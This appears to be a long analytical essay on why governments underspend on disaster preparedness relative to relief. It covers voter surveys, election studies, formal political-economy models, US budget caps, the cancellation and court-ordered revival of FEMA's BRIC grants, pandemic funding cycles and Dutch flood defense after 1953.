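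In the same study, members of the public learned how much their state spent on disaster relief and on preparedness, how much states spent on average, and how much damage past disasters had done. Gilens and colleagues report that the average respondent wanted about six times the current spending on both. This shows strong support for more spending, but not for moving money from relief to preparedness. If a state spent $10 on relief for every $1 on preparedness, multiplying both by six would leave the ratio at 10 to 1.

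Legislators also told Anderson and colleagues that they respond less to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than to their wishes on relief. Better polling might correct mistaken beliefs, but not this weaker response. The legislators did say they were open to spending more on preparedness, so they don't seem to oppose it in principle.

Given Healy and Malhotra's findings on elections, a legislator who thinks that voters "care more" about relief could be wrong about what constituents say they want but right about what will change their votes. Showing that legislator a survey in which voters favor preparedness wouldn't necessarily change the legislator's decisions.

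Some evidence suggests that officials' beliefs about voters affect what they do. Gilens and colleagues cite a study of Canadian local politicians by Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas, in which those who thought voters cared about more than the short term were more supportive of long-term investment. But this could be because politicians who favor such investment like to think voters agree with them.

In an experiment, Mullin and Hansen told randomly chosen local officials that a local newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. These officials were then more willing to support repairs that required a substantial tax increase. Presumably the coverage made them expect voters to notice if they did nothing, since it didn't make the repairs any more useful.

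### Why surveys and election results disagree

The surveys and the election results don't directly contradict each other. Gilens and colleagues told people what a governor had done and then asked for their reaction, while Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted without that information. Voters can want preparedness and still not reward it if they rarely learn who paid for it or whether it worked.

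The top of the confidence interval in Healy and Malhotra's results is a gain of only about 0.12 percentage points when preparedness spending rises from $1 to $10 a person. If everyone who knew about the spending reacted as strongly as survey respondents did to the imaginary governor, by about 10 points, then at most about one voter in 80 could have known. That is possible for programs that cost a few dollars a person. If the real reaction were a tenth as strong, up to about one voter in eight could have known. The comparison is rough because respondents weren't told how much the governor spent, but it shows that ignorance doesn't have to be the whole explanation, and that informed voters would probably react less strongly than the survey respondents did.

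Weak preferences would help to explain the difference. On the same scale from 0 to 1, Gilens and colleagues' respondents gave disasters 0.70, highways and bridges 0.69, and health 0.74. So people want more spending on disasters about as much as on highways and bridges, and few choose a governor on that basis. Voters may therefore care about disaster spending without it showing in election results.

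In Healy and Malhotra's study, relief spending on shared benefits, such as clearing fallen trees from streets, also won no votes. This is hard to reconcile with the view that voters only lack information, because residents would almost certainly notice that the trees were gone. However, they may not know which government paid for the work.

Other evidence suggests that voters do judge preparedness soon after a disaster. Gilens and colleagues describe a study by Arceneaux and Stein of a large American city that flooded shortly before a mayoral election. Most residents had an opinion on whether government policies had left their neighborhood better or worse prepared, and those opinions were related to whether they opposed the mayor. Hartmann cites a study by Cavalcanti in which Brazilian voters rewarded the president's party for preparedness spending after a drought, although the effect was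 smaller and less reliable than for relief.

But *The Politics of Disaster Relief*, a review of dozens of studies, concludes that citizens reward relief and punish a slow response regardless of how well the government had prepared. News coverage may contribute to this, since it tends to focus on a disaster's current impact, and a rescue is much easier to film than damage that was prevented.

The surveys indicate that most Americans don't oppose preparedness, but election results suggest that they don't base their votes on it. The most likely explanation is that their support is sincere but weak and they have very little information. How much each factor contributes is still unknown.

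### How to tell ignorance from indifference

The most direct test would be an experiment during a real election. Researchers could choose towns where an incumbent had recently funded flood protection and send one of three letters to voters in randomly selected precincts. The first would say only who had funded the project, the second would add how much damage it had already prevented, and the third would describe relief that the same incumbent had provided. The researchers would then compare actual votes across precincts rather than rely on what people say they would do.

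If naming the incumbent were enough to win votes, voters' ignorance would be the main problem. If only the letters with proof of success won votes, Hartmann's explanation would be more plausible, and governments would need to measure and publish what their projects prevent. If letters about relief won votes and neither kind of letter about preparedness did, that would be good evidence that voters really are indifferent to preparedness. Only a large experiment could convincingly show no effect, because a realistic effect might be a fraction of a percentage point.

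But letters might fail for other reasons. Hartmann warns that information campaigns may not be enough where people have little experience of a government that works, and suggests that seeing a successful project would persuade them more. Researchers could test this after a storm by comparing towns where a wall had held with similar towns that had no wall, but they would need to ask residents whether they knew about the wall and who had built it. If people who knew were no more likely to support the incumbent, lack of information would be a poor explanation.

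A similar experiment with legislators could show whether their mistaken beliefs affect their votes. Researchers could give a random half of a legislature accurate polls from their own districts, then compare how the two halves vote on the next budget. If they voted no differently, something else would have to explain the low spending, perhaps legislators' expectations about what wins votes or the budget rules they work under.

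## Models in which nobody is irrational

A government can spend too little on preparedness even if voters want more of it and politicians know that they do. Economists and political scientists have shown this with formal models, in which they specify what each person wants and knows and then work out how each would act. The voters in these models are neither shortsighted nor forgetful. Depending on the model, the government underspends because of what voters can't see, who pays for the damage or how a legislature counts its spending, and each cause has a different remedy.

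### When a flood wall looks like a favor to contractors

In *Preventing Prevention* (2019), Gailmard and Patty asked why voters would keep re-electing politicians they know spend too little on preparedness. In their model, as Hartmann describes it, voters see what the incumbent spent before a disaster, whether a disaster happened and what relief followed. They don't know how likely the disaster was or whether the incumbent is corrupt. A corrupt politician profits from preparedness spending, and so will spend even when residents don't need the protection.

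Suppose one incumbent in five is corrupt and always builds a flood wall. Honest incumbents build only when the risk is high, which happens 30% of the time. Out of 100 incumbents, all 20 corrupt ones and 24 of the 80 honest ones will build. A voter who sees a wall being built should therefore infer that the incumbent has a 20 in 44 chance of being corrupt, or about 45%. A challenger has only a 20% chance of being corrupt, so the voter does better to replace the incumbent. An incumbent who builds nothing must be honest, so the voter re-elects them.

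An honest incumbent who sees a high risk now has to choose between protecting the town and staying in office. If honest incumbents prefer to stay in office, they stop building. Only corrupt incumbents then build, so a wall becomes proof of corruption and voters have even more reason to be suspicious. Voters keep re-electing the 80% of incumbents who build nothing, although they know they are getting too little protection. Gailmard and Patty also find very high re-election rates, too little spending, and voters who would punish anyone who spent more.

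Voters can lose far more than they gain by replacing every incumbent who builds. Suppose each wall costs $1 million and prevents $4 million of damage when the risk is high, but only $500,000 when it is low. An honest incumbent, who builds only when the risk is high, then provides an average net benefit of $900,000 a term, and a corrupt one, who always builds, provides $550,000. Suppose also that there are only two terms, so nobody worries about re-election in the second. If voters re-elected everyone, they would gain an average of $830,000 in each term. Replacing every builder raises the second term's gain to about $890,000, because fewer corrupt politicians remain. But it cuts the first term's gain to $110,000, because honest incumbents no longer build.

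Voters would be better off if they could promise in advance not to punish politicians who build protective walls. But once a wall is built, voters have no reason to keep that promise, because the election only decides who governs next.

The model is more convincing where officials often profit from public works than where corruption is rare. If only one incumbent in 50 were corrupt, building a wall would raise the perceived chance that the incumbent is corrupt from 2% to about 6%, and almost any other reason to like the incumbent would outweigh that.

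Hartmann found that a corruption conviction did not change the credit candidates received for preparedness work. This is a weak test of the model because the interviewers told respondents about each candidate's record, and a project can't reveal corruption that voters already know about. Writing a preparedness plan also offers fewer chances to profit than awarding a construction contract. However, relief work still won more support than preparedness work in the experiment, so something other than suspicion of corruption probably explains the gap. A better test would leave out the candidates' records and vary whether an independent engineer had judged a project necessary.

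If Gailmard and Patty are right, telling voters that preparedness usually saves several times its cost won't help much, because voters can believe this and still doubt that their own town needs a wall. It would help more if independent experts published the local risk before officials decide and auditors checked the contracts, because an honest incumbent could then build without looking corrupt.

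Survey respondents in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* preferred a governor who had raised preparedness spending, even with higher taxes, while the model predicts that voters would punish such a governor. This is evidence against the model, but it isn't decisive, because the governor was hypothetical and respondents had no contractors to suspect. Healy and Malhotra's election results are also inconclusive. They found no clear reward or punishment for preparedness spending, but punishment would rarely be observed if most incumbents avoid projects that look suspicious. Stronger evidence against the model would be a finding that incumbents who build preparedness projects win no more votes in places with independent risk assessments and audited contracts than they do elsewhere.

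### Preparing for something that probably won't happen

Officials can neglect preparedness to protect their reputations even if nobody suspects corruption. *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2015) models a policymaker who wants to keep the job. The public sees only how things turned out, not the policymaker's ability or actions. If a crisis could be catastrophic, the public would want some effort to go into preventing it, but if the crisis is rare enough, the policymaker works instead on things that improve people's lives when no crisis happens.

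A mayor might have time either to check the levees or to improve the bus service. If a serious flood has a 2% chance of happening during the mayor's term, there is a 98% chance that voters will judge the mayor without seeing the levees tested. Publishing levee inspections and the results of emergency drills could make this hidden work visible to voters. If mayors neglected levees just as much where inspectors published their findings, hidden effort would be a poor explanation for the neglect.

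*The Problem of Prevention* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) shows that visible preparation can also hurt an official. In their model, competent officials know whether the risk of a disaster is high or low, and incompetent ones guess. An official who prepares reveals that he or she believes the risk is high. If no disaster follows, voters become slightly more inclined to think the risk was low and the official misjudged it.

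Suppose half of all officials are competent, and the chance of a flood during a term is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. Voters assume that officials prepare only if they believe the risk is high. This is how likely voters would think it that the official is competent, with the chance of each outcome if the risk really is high:

| What the official does | No flood (90% chance) | Flood (10% chance) |
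|---|---|---|
| Prepares | 48.8% | 64.5% |
| Does not prepare | 51.2% | 15.4% |

A challenger has a 50% chance of being competent. An official who knows the risk is high therefore has a 90% chance of losing the election after preparing, and a 90% chance of winning after doing nothing. Benoît and Dubra prove that if voters interpret preparations this way, and the disaster has less than a 50% chance of happening even when the risk is high, an official who cares only about re-election always acts as if the risk were low.

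They apply this to New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina. The historical record implied a 2.4% chance of a Category 5 hurricane in any four-year period and a 4.7% chance in any eight. Leaving the levees as they were was therefore unlikely to hurt an official's reputation, even though it was a very bad bet for the city.

The weak point of the argument is that an official who prepares loses little reputation in a quiet term. In the example, the loss is just over one point, which matters only if voters have nothing else to judge the official by. Benoît and Dubra acknowledge that other decisions may outweigh the effect. An official who is unprepared when disaster strikes loses about 35 points. An official who cared about average reputation, and not only about beating the challenger, would prepare, because the average is 50.4% with preparation and 47.6% without it. The model therefore fits officials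 in close races better than those in safe seats, and finding that both prepared equally little would be evidence against it.

Longer terms would help in principle, because the disaster would be more likely to happen before voters decide. But Benoît and Dubra put the return period of a Category 5 hurricane near New Orleans at 165 years, so a term would have to last at least 114 years to have an even chance of including one. Guaranteed re-election would remove officials' reason to hide the risk, but also their reason to work at assessing it. Publishing an independent estimate of the risk seems more practical, because an official who follows it doesn't risk their own reputation on the forecast. Publishing only what officials spend might help in Fox and Van Weelden's model, but it would not solve this problem.

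Quiet years can also mislead officials who don't care about re-election. Benoît and Dubra show that people with less information about a risk should lower their estimate of it faster when nothing goes wrong. Suppose an engineer and a mayor both put the yearly chance of a flood at 1%, but the engineer's estimate rests on ten times as much evidence. After 50 years without a flood, the engineer could correctly lower the estimate to 0.95% and the mayor to 0.67%. Suppose also that a $3 million wall would prevent $15 million of damage in a flood. Over the next 50 years, at a 3% discount rate, its benefit-cost ratio would be 1.2 by the engineer's estimate and 0.9 by the mayor's, so the mayor would reject the wall despite having reasoned correctly.

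If this explanation is right, spending on preparedness should fall during quiet periods, most of all in places with short records. The remedy would be to let those with the longest records set the safety standard, and not to relax it after a few quiet decades.

### When somebody else pays for the damage

A town may also decline to protect itself because it expects others to pay for the damage. The economist James Buchanan named this problem the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975. A Samaritan who can't bear to leave victims without help can't credibly threaten to refuse it, and people who know this have less reason to protect themselves.

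In *Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy*, Coate (1995) modelled a society of rich altruists and poor people who might suffer a loss. If the government gives the poor money, they may skip insurance and rely on charity if a loss comes. A government that refused to help afterwards wouldn't solve this, because private donors would still step in. Coate's solution is for the government to give the poor insurance instead of cash.

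The same reasoning applies to a county that expects federal aid. Suppose the county could spend $10 million on a project that would avoid $30 million of repairs to public buildings and roads, and the federal government would pay 75% of those repairs. The project would save the country a net $20 million. But the county's share of the repairs is only $7.5 million, so it declines to build because it would lose $2.5 million.

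A federal grant for 75% of the project reverses the county's decision. The county then pays $2.5 million and saves $7.5 million. The federal government pays $7.5 million for the project but avoids $22.5 million of repairs, saving a net $15 million.

Without a grant, the benefit-cost ratio that a project needs before the county gains rises quickly with the federal share of repairs:

| Federal share of repairs | Benefit-cost ratio at which the county breaks even |
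|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 90% | 10 |

If a grant covers the same share of the project as Washington would pay of the repairs, the break-even ratio returns to 1. In this example a much smaller grant would be enough, since the county comes out ahead if the grant covers more than 25% of the project. Too large a grant can make a county want projects that cost more than they save. If Washington paid 90% of projects and 75% of repairs, a county would gain from any project that returned more than 40 cents on the dollar. That is a good reason to require a benefit-cost analysis before awarding a grant.

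Relief covers much less of private losses. Healy and Malhotra's figures imply roughly $12 billion of federal relief per presidential term, compared with about $47 billion of recorded damage in the three years before an election. Even if all of that relief had gone to the owners of damaged property and crops, it would have covered only about a quarter of the damage. An owner who expects to get a quarter of a loss back should still pay for any protection with a benefit-cost ratio above about 1.3. Raising the riverside house in the earlier example would cost $80,000 and prevent $238,000 of damage. The owner would otherwise bear about $178,000 of that damage, so relief alone is not a good reason to refuse.

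This also weakens the county example. If the project spared residents another $10 million of private losses, and relief would have covered a quarter of that, the county and its residents together would save $15 million on a $10 million project, so it would be worth building without a grant. The dilemma is therefore most serious for projects that mainly protect public property, or where county officials care more about the county's budget than about residents' losses.

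People also have to expect aid before they can rely on it. Garbarino, Möhrle and colleagues found that German households expected much less than their government usually pays. American farmers, who often receive federal disaster aid, do seem to take it into account. Deryugina and Kirwan, in *Does the Samaritans Dilemma Matter?*, estimate that expected bailouts substantially affect farmers' decisions about crop insurance and reduce their spending on farm inputs.

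Fried (2021), in *Seawalls and Stilts*, estimated the size of the problem for storms in the United States. In the model, storms hit households and firms at random. Owners can buy insurance and invest in protection, while the government pays for part of the damage and subsidizes protection. Fried compared versions of this economy with and without each policy. Aid alone reduced the stock of protective investment by 5% and added $3.2 billion a year to storm damage, about 40% of FEMA's yearly aid for storms. The subsidies more than offset this, so federal disaster policy as a whole increased protection.

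Private owners make all the investment decisions in Fried's model, so we can learn little from it about how county officials behave. The model also assumes that no one can move between regions, which excludes the possibility that aid encourages people to settle on a dangerous coast. Every owner in the model receives the subsidy automatically, whereas applicants to BRIC requested more than three times the money available. A county that applies but gets no grant faces the $2.5 million loss again.

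Some evidence suggests that federal support affects where people build. *Removing development incentives in risky areas promotes climate adaptation* found less development on the parts of the coast where Congress withdrew that support, but more in neighboring areas. Congress withdrew disaster assistance, flood insurance and infrastructure money together, so it isn't clear how much of the change was due to disaster assistance.

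Washington could instead pay a smaller share of repairs in counties that had refused to protect themselves. But a government that finds it hard to refuse victims will also find it hard to carry out this threat after a flood, so grants and compulsory insurance are more dependable. Grants also have a drawback if Gailmard and Patty are right, because corrupt officials would welcome contracts paid for mostly by federal taxpayers. The clearest evidence against the Samaritan's dilemma would be that counties that had to pay more of their own repair bills did not protect themselves any better than other counties.

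### Sharing credit and blame

Several governments usually share responsibility for a disaster, which may weaken each one's reasons to prepare. Depoorter (2006), in *Horizontal Political Externalities*, argues that one government's preparations also protect the others from blame by making a failure less likely. Each government ignores this benefit to the others and so prepares too little.

Suppose that if a city is badly prepared for floods, the mayor, the governor and the president can each expect to lose 4 points of support from the blame. A flood wall would prevent this, but the mayor would lose 5 points for raising taxes to pay for it. The mayor therefore doesn't build the wall, even though with it the three leaders together would lose 5 points instead of 12.

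Relief creates the opposite incentive, because a government that acts quickly makes the others look slow. Depoorter concludes that governments therefore compete to provide relief and may provide too much. This fits Gasper and Reeves's finding that governors gain votes when a president refuses their request for a disaster declaration. Depoorter adds that governments can blame each other after a disaster, which reduces the total blame as well as dividing it.

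Sharing responsibility can make people less careful even when they fully share the harm. Benoît and Dubra model a safety system that fails only if every person in it fails, and show that each person takes less care as the number of people grows. Adding people can therefore make an accident more or less likely. They cite an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which two-person crews in simulated cockpits were hardly better than one person at noticing faults. A mayor who expects the state and FEMA to catch mistakes may similarly check the evacuation plan less carefully.

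The remedy would be to make one government clearly responsible for each levee or plan, but that may be difficult. Otero-Felipe, Rodríguez-Zepeda and Sánchez Ferrer point out in *When Disaster Strikes* that citizens have a limited understanding of which level of government does what, even when the law is clear, and that ideology and party loyalty also complicate their judgment. A government might therefore need to put its name on the levee, in addition to being named in the statute. If governments that voters clearly held responsible prepared no better than those that could pass on the blame, Depoorter's explanation would be wrong.

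None of these models makes neglect inevitable, and some governments do prepare. Bussell (2025), in *Shocks and Politics*, argues that this happens when ruling elites fear that another disaster could lead to political instability, and when the state is capable of acting. This is compatible with Depoorter's theory, since leaders who fear losing power can't expect to escape the consequences by blaming someone else.

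### Budget rules that make relief look free

In the county example, Washington would save $15 million by paying for most of the project, but budget rules may give it a reason to refuse. In 2023, Congress capped discretionary spending, the part of the budget it sets through yearly appropriations, for the next two fiscal years. The Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions to the Fiscal Responsibility Act's Discretionary Spending Limits* explains that the caps rise to allow for certain kinds of spending, including emergencies, disaster relief and wildfire suppression. For 2024, the Congressional Budget Office (2024) counted $28.5 billion of emergency spending, $20.4 billion of disaster relief and $2.65 billion of wildfire suppression on top of caps of $1,590 billion.

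Suppose spending has already reached the cap. Congress can give the county its $7.5 million grant only by taking the money from another program, whose supporters will object. If the flood comes, Congress can pay $22.5 million for repairs without cutting anything, because the cap rises by the same amount. Legislators who accept the benefit-cost ratio still have a reason to wait, even though the repairs would cost taxpayers three times as much as the grant.

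Most federal disaster money beyond the regular budgets of FEMA's relief fund and the disaster loan program comes from supplemental appropriations, which Congress usually labels as emergency spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disasters and the Federal Budget*. A 2011 law added a separate adjustment, with a legal maximum, that raises the spending caps for the cost of major disasters. The Service's *Calculation and Use of the Disaster Relief Allowable Adjustment* describes it as a new approach to paying for relief. Its *Wildfire and the Budget in the 119th Congress* explains that wildfire money can exceed the caps in three ways, one of which applies only to suppression. Money for putting out a fire can therefore raise the cap when money for clearing brush beforehand would have to compete with other programs.

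The Congressional Research Service notes that FEMA's relief fund also pays for some mitigation after a declared disaster. The rules are therefore biased against spending money before a disaster, whatever the money is for.

Congress can also interpret the rules loosely when it wants to. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, complains that Congress labels spending on routine government operations as emergency spending. It calculates that two supplemental laws passed between fiscal years 2023 and 2025 contained $206 billion of disaster relief and emergency foreign aid, more than the $182 billion by which the 2023 law was supposed to reduce the deficit over the same years. Congress could probably find a way to exempt flood walls too, so the caps may partly reflect legislators' existing preference for relief.

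Relief can look free even without a cap if nobody has budgeted for it. Phillips, Smith and Debelle (2025), in *Budgeting for Natural Disasters*, report that Australia's budget projections leave out future disaster spending, even though the total is predictable. Debelle, a former deputy governor of the country's central bank, points out that mitigation then appears as a cost while the savings on recovery are invisible. If Washington budgeted this way, the county's grant would appear as $7.5 million of new spending, but the $22.5 million saved on repairs would not appear because the budget had never included those repairs.

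*Budgeting for disasters* (Phaup and Kirschner 2010) recommends recording the expected cost of disasters before they happen. A project that lowered the expected cost would then show an immediate saving, which a budget committee could set against the price of the grant. Exempting preparedness from the caps would be simpler, but Cato's complaint suggests that every agency would then have a reason to describe its programs as preparedness.

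The 2023 caps can't explain the gap between relief and preparedness spending that Healy and Malhotra measured from 1985 to 2004, though earlier spending limits may have had a similar effect. If budget rules are an important cause, preparedness should receive a larger share of disaster spending in years without caps and in countries that budget for expected losses. If its share doesn't differ in either comparison, changing the rules would probably achieve little.

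## What governments spent before and after disasters

Between 1985 and 2004, American federal spending on disaster relief jumped after a run of disasters and stayed high, while spending on preparedness hardly moved. If politicians prepared only when a disaster had frightened them, preparedness budgets should instead have jumped after each disaster and shrunk as the memory faded.

Over those years the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, by Healy and Malhotra's count. They also break the figures down by election, counting the three fiscal years before each one:

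| Election | Relief per person | Preparedness per person | Preparedness per $1 of relief | The same without firefighting grants | Relief per $1 of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | 28¢ | 28¢ | 11¢ |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.02 | 14¢ | 14¢ | 6¢ |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.22 | 3¢ | 3¢ | 16¢ |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.75 | 5¢ | 5¢ | 21¢ |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $3.55 | 5¢ | 1¢ | 59¢ |

The ratio fell from 28 cents to 5 cents even though preparedness spending was not cut for most of the period. Between the 1988 and 2000 elections, preparedness spending rose by about a quarter per person, and the ratio fell because relief rose sevenfold. Before the 2004 election, preparedness spending other than firefighting grants dropped from $1.59 to $0.53 a person. Healy and Malhotra think the government's attention had shifted to terrorism, which was also the reason for most of the new firefighting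 grants.

Worse disasters explain only part of the growth in relief. Damage roughly doubled between the 1992 and 1996 cycles, while relief per person rose fivefold. By 2004 damage had fallen by almost half, yet relief had nearly doubled. Some of that increase may be aid to New York after the September 11 attacks, which FEMA paid through its usual disaster programs.

FEMA officials in Oakland told Healy and Malhotra that the shift toward relief was a response to criticism. After the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics attacked the government for failing to help victims, so the government got better at helping them.

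The totals are less reliable than the trend. They leave out disaster loans, which averaged $1.81 billion a year, although borrowers repay much of that. They must also leave out most of the Army Corps of Engineers' spending on levees. In the early 2000s Congress gave the Corps more than $300 million a year for flood control on the lower Mississippi and its tributaries alone, more than Healy and Malhotra's figure for all federal preparedness. Adding that $300 million would raise average preparedness spending from 6 cents per dollar of relief to 16 cents. Relief would still be far larger, but the often-quoted ratio of fifteen to one probably exaggerates the gap.

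### Mitigation money that waits for a disaster

Much of the preparedness spending in these figures also comes after a disaster, because FEMA's largest mitigation program, the Hazard Mitigation Grant Program, provides money only after the president declares one. A state with a serious flood risk gets little from the program in a decade with few declared disasters.

Funding mitigation after a disaster has some advantages. Owners of flooded houses are more willing to sell them, and a town that has to rebuild a bridge anyway can build it higher. But the money also arrives when local officials are busiest, and the president must approve it. For much of 2025, President Trump approved disaster declarations without the mitigation grants that states had asked for.

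Recent budgets allow a rough comparison with the older figures. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2023, FEMA offered $4.8 billion through BRIC, its main program for mitigation before a disaster, or about $1.2 billion a year. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2021 infrastructure law provided another $3.5 billion for flood mitigation and $500 million for a loan fund, or about $800 million a year over five years. The combined total of about $2 billion a year is about 10 cents for every dollar of the $20.4 billion that Congress allowed for disaster relief above its spending caps in 2024.

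That is an improvement on 5 cents, though the two figures cover different programs and the $20.4 billion includes some mitigation. The higher figure also counts money offered, not money committed. By March 2026, FEMA had obligated, or legally committed, only about $1 billion of the BRIC money, which comes to little more than 1 cent per dollar of relief when spread over the four years.

According to Legis1, a site that follows Congress, an audit found that the Army Corps has relied heavily on supplemental appropriations to pay for disaster preparedness and response since 2004. Congress usually passes these appropriations after a disaster.

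### How FEMA's main preparedness program began and ended

Prompted by Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria the year before, Congress created the basis for BRIC in the Disaster Recovery Reform Act of October 2018. The law was meant to make mitigation money less dependent on disasters. Under it, the president "may" make the 6% set-aside that provides most of BRIC's money, so each administration decides whether to do so. The monthly accounts of FEMA's relief fund show no new money set aside for BRIC since March 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

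FEMA opened a competition for $750 million of BRIC grants on January 6, 2025, two weeks before President Trump took office, and withdrew it in mid-February. On April 4 it announced that it was ending the program. It said that $882 million from the infrastructure law would go back to the Treasury or to Congress, and that it would take back any grant money that states had not yet received. In May the agency told a House committee that it had made BRIC's money available within its disaster relief fund, which meant that money Congress had set aside for preparedness could now pay for relief.

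*When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (Brey, 2026) describes how Highlands, New Jersey, a borough of about 5,000 residents, lost a federal grant for flood protection. Hurricane Sandy had left eight feet of water on its main street in 2012. The borough planned new drains, pumps and wetlands, and a basin under a sports field to hold stormwater from the hill above, at a cost of about $16 million. In 2024 it learned that it would get $12 million from FEMA's BRIC program, nearly as much as its annual budget. FEMA cancelled the program before any of the money arrived, and Highlands began looking for ways to pay for the plan piece by piece, with little hope of finishing it.

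Twenty states sued over BRIC's termination in July 2025. The official running FEMA then said that the agency "has not ended the BRIC program, contrary to publicity otherwise". In August a judge barred the government from spending BRIC's money on anything else, and on December 11 ruled the termination unlawful. The judge found that it violated both the 2024 appropriations law and the constitutional separation of powers, according to *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026), a critical blog post on the program by Bureaucracy Times.

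The ruling did not require FEMA to fund any particular project, and it left the agency free to replace BRIC with another mitigation program. FEMA gave no date for restarting BRIC, so the states went back to court in February 2026. On March 6 the judge gave the agency 21 days to open a new competition. FEMA (2026) told states on March 18 that it was returning the program to its "original, statutory intent", and it opened the competition on March 25, two days before the deadline. It offered $1 billion for two fiscal years and took applications until July 23. According to a FEMA bulletin, no state or other applicant could win more than 15% of the money, or $150 million.

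### Slow administration and political choice

Little BRIC money had reached communities by April 2025, and the program's cancellation doesn't explain why. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this in *FEMA Should Improve Subgrant Review Timelines*, published in autumn 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times, the office found that by March 2025 FEMA had awarded 1,245 projects worth $2.5 billion, about half of what it had available. FEMA had paid out $62 million and completed the paperwork on 37 projects. Another 700 applications, worth $2.2 billion, were in the second stage of its review.

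Almost five years after opening the first competition in 2020, FEMA had paid out less than 3% of the money it had awarded. Part of the delay is normal, because FEMA reimburses communities for work they have already done, and a flood wall takes years to design and build. But GAO also found that FEMA typically took seven to nine months to finish reviewing an application and award the money, and communities said such delays could raise their costs. GAO made seven recommendations, including that FEMA set performance goals and look for ways to speed up its reviews.

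FEMA then awarded nothing from April 2025 to March 2026, for a different reason. At its usual pace, it would probably have decided most of the 700 waiting applications by then. Bureaucracy Times complains that GAO's summary treats these months as a timeline problem and never mentions the lawsuit. The complaint is fair, but it applies only to those months.

The Congressional Research Service's figures for each year's competition show both effects. These are the amounts as of March 29, 2026:

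| Fiscal year | Selected for funding | Obligated | Share of money obligated | Share of projects with any money obligated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $487 million | $251 million | 51% | 93% |
| 2021 | $987 million | $364 million | 37% | 93% |
| 2022 | $2.2 billion | $359 million | 16% | 76% |
| 2023 | $991 million | $39 million | 4% | 26% |

Nearly all the projects from the first two competitions had received some funding before the cancellation, but often not the full amount. FEMA approves large projects in phases, which probably explains why its obligations come to $1 billion while GAO counts $2.5 billion in awards. The political decision to cancel hurt the 2023 projects most. Highlands and many others learned only in 2024 that FEMA had selected them, so they were still under review when the cancellation came.

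Slow administration also made the political decision easier to carry out because it left more projects unbuilt. FEMA let fully funded projects finish if construction had begun, but it cancelled those that were still on paper.

The cuts reached beyond BRIC. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, paused payments on all its grants in February 2025 and ended 362 of them by September. GAO's *DHS Grants* reports that the terminations took back about $1 billion, almost all of it from FEMA grants. Officials told GAO that they had followed the secretary's directions. The department later had to reverse many of these decisions, and some mitigation projects were delayed by nearly a year.

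None of this is good evidence about voters. The administration cancelled BRIC in its first months, when the next election was far off, and gave waste as its reason. It may have expected voters not to punish it, as Healy and Malhotra's results would suggest. But twenty states sued to keep the program and Congress had funded it twice, so many elected officials wanted preparedness money when someone else paid most of the cost. By late October 2026, FEMA was releasing some money again. Besides its new $400 million flood offer, it had awarded nearly $900 million in grants, though that total, from Lawrence, combines recovery with mitigation.

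### Pandemic money after SARS, Ebola and COVID-19

Pandemic spending follows the pattern of crisis and neglect more closely than flood spending does. SARS, a coronavirus that spread from China in 2003, infected about 8,100 people worldwide and killed 774. Canada had the worst outbreak outside Asia, and Ontario responded by stockpiling about 55 million protective masks. By 2017 more than 80% of the stockpile had expired, and the province had started to destroy the masks without replacing them. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, Ontario's hospitals were short of masks.

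American spending has risen and fallen in the same way. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress raised the main federal grant for state and local health emergencies to about $940 million. By 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic reached the United States, the grant had fallen to $675 million. A companion program for hospitals shrank from $515 million in 2004 to about $276 million in 2020. These are cuts of 28% and 46% before adjusting for inflation.

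Congress provided larger sums through one-off emergency appropriations. It approved about $6.1 billion in 2005 and 2006 when it feared bird flu, about $7.7 billion during the swine flu pandemic of 2009, and $5.4 billion in December 2014 in response to Ebola in West Africa. Part of the Ebola money went to preparedness, paying for laboratories and disease surveillance in poor countries over five years.

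In February 2016 the White House asked Congress for $1.9 billion to fight Zika, a virus that causes birth defects. Congress took until September to approve $1.1 billion. In the meantime the administration moved about $510 million of unspent Ebola money to Zika. By early 2018 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was planning to scale back its outbreak prevention in 39 of 49 countries because the Ebola money was about to run out. Congress then replaced part of it.

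Nobody had to vote for those cuts. Emergency appropriations expire, and the laboratory technicians they pay for lose their funding unless Congress acts again. A politician who would never campaign against disease surveillance can let its funding lapse by doing nothing. This is one reason to doubt that shrinking budgets reflect what voters or legislators want, since they may result only from using temporary money for permanent work.

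The amounts were much larger after COVID-19, but the share for preparedness was tiny. Congress approved about $4.6 trillion for the pandemic, most of it to support households and businesses. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic, or 1.4 cents for each dollar of the response. Congress never funded the plan. The 2023 law that capped discretionary spending also cancelled about $27 billion of unspent COVID money, and the main law on pandemic preparedness expired that September.

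Unlike the lapse of the Ebola money, the federal government's later steps were deliberate. In 2025 it tried to withdraw $11.4 billion of pandemic-era grants from state and local health agencies, stopped 22 vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, and proposed to end the hospital program. In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization.

International funding rose after COVID-19, but by much less than experts had asked for. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that poorer countries needed another $10.5 billion a year from international sources for preparedness. The Pandemic Fund, which governments set up that year to help fill the gap, raised roughly $2 billion in its first two years.

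### Dutch flood defense since 1953

The Netherlands has kept paying for flood defense for more than seventy years after the disaster that prompted it. On the night of January 31, 1953, a North Sea storm broke through the dikes in the southwest and killed 1,836 people. Engineers had warned since the 1930s that the dikes were too low, but the government had other priorities, above all rebuilding after the war.

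The government appointed a commission within three weeks. Parliament passed the commission's plan into law in 1958, and the country spent the next four decades closing off estuaries and raising dikes. The last of the major barriers, near Rotterdam, opened in 1997, when presumably few of the members of parliament who had approved the plan were still in politics.

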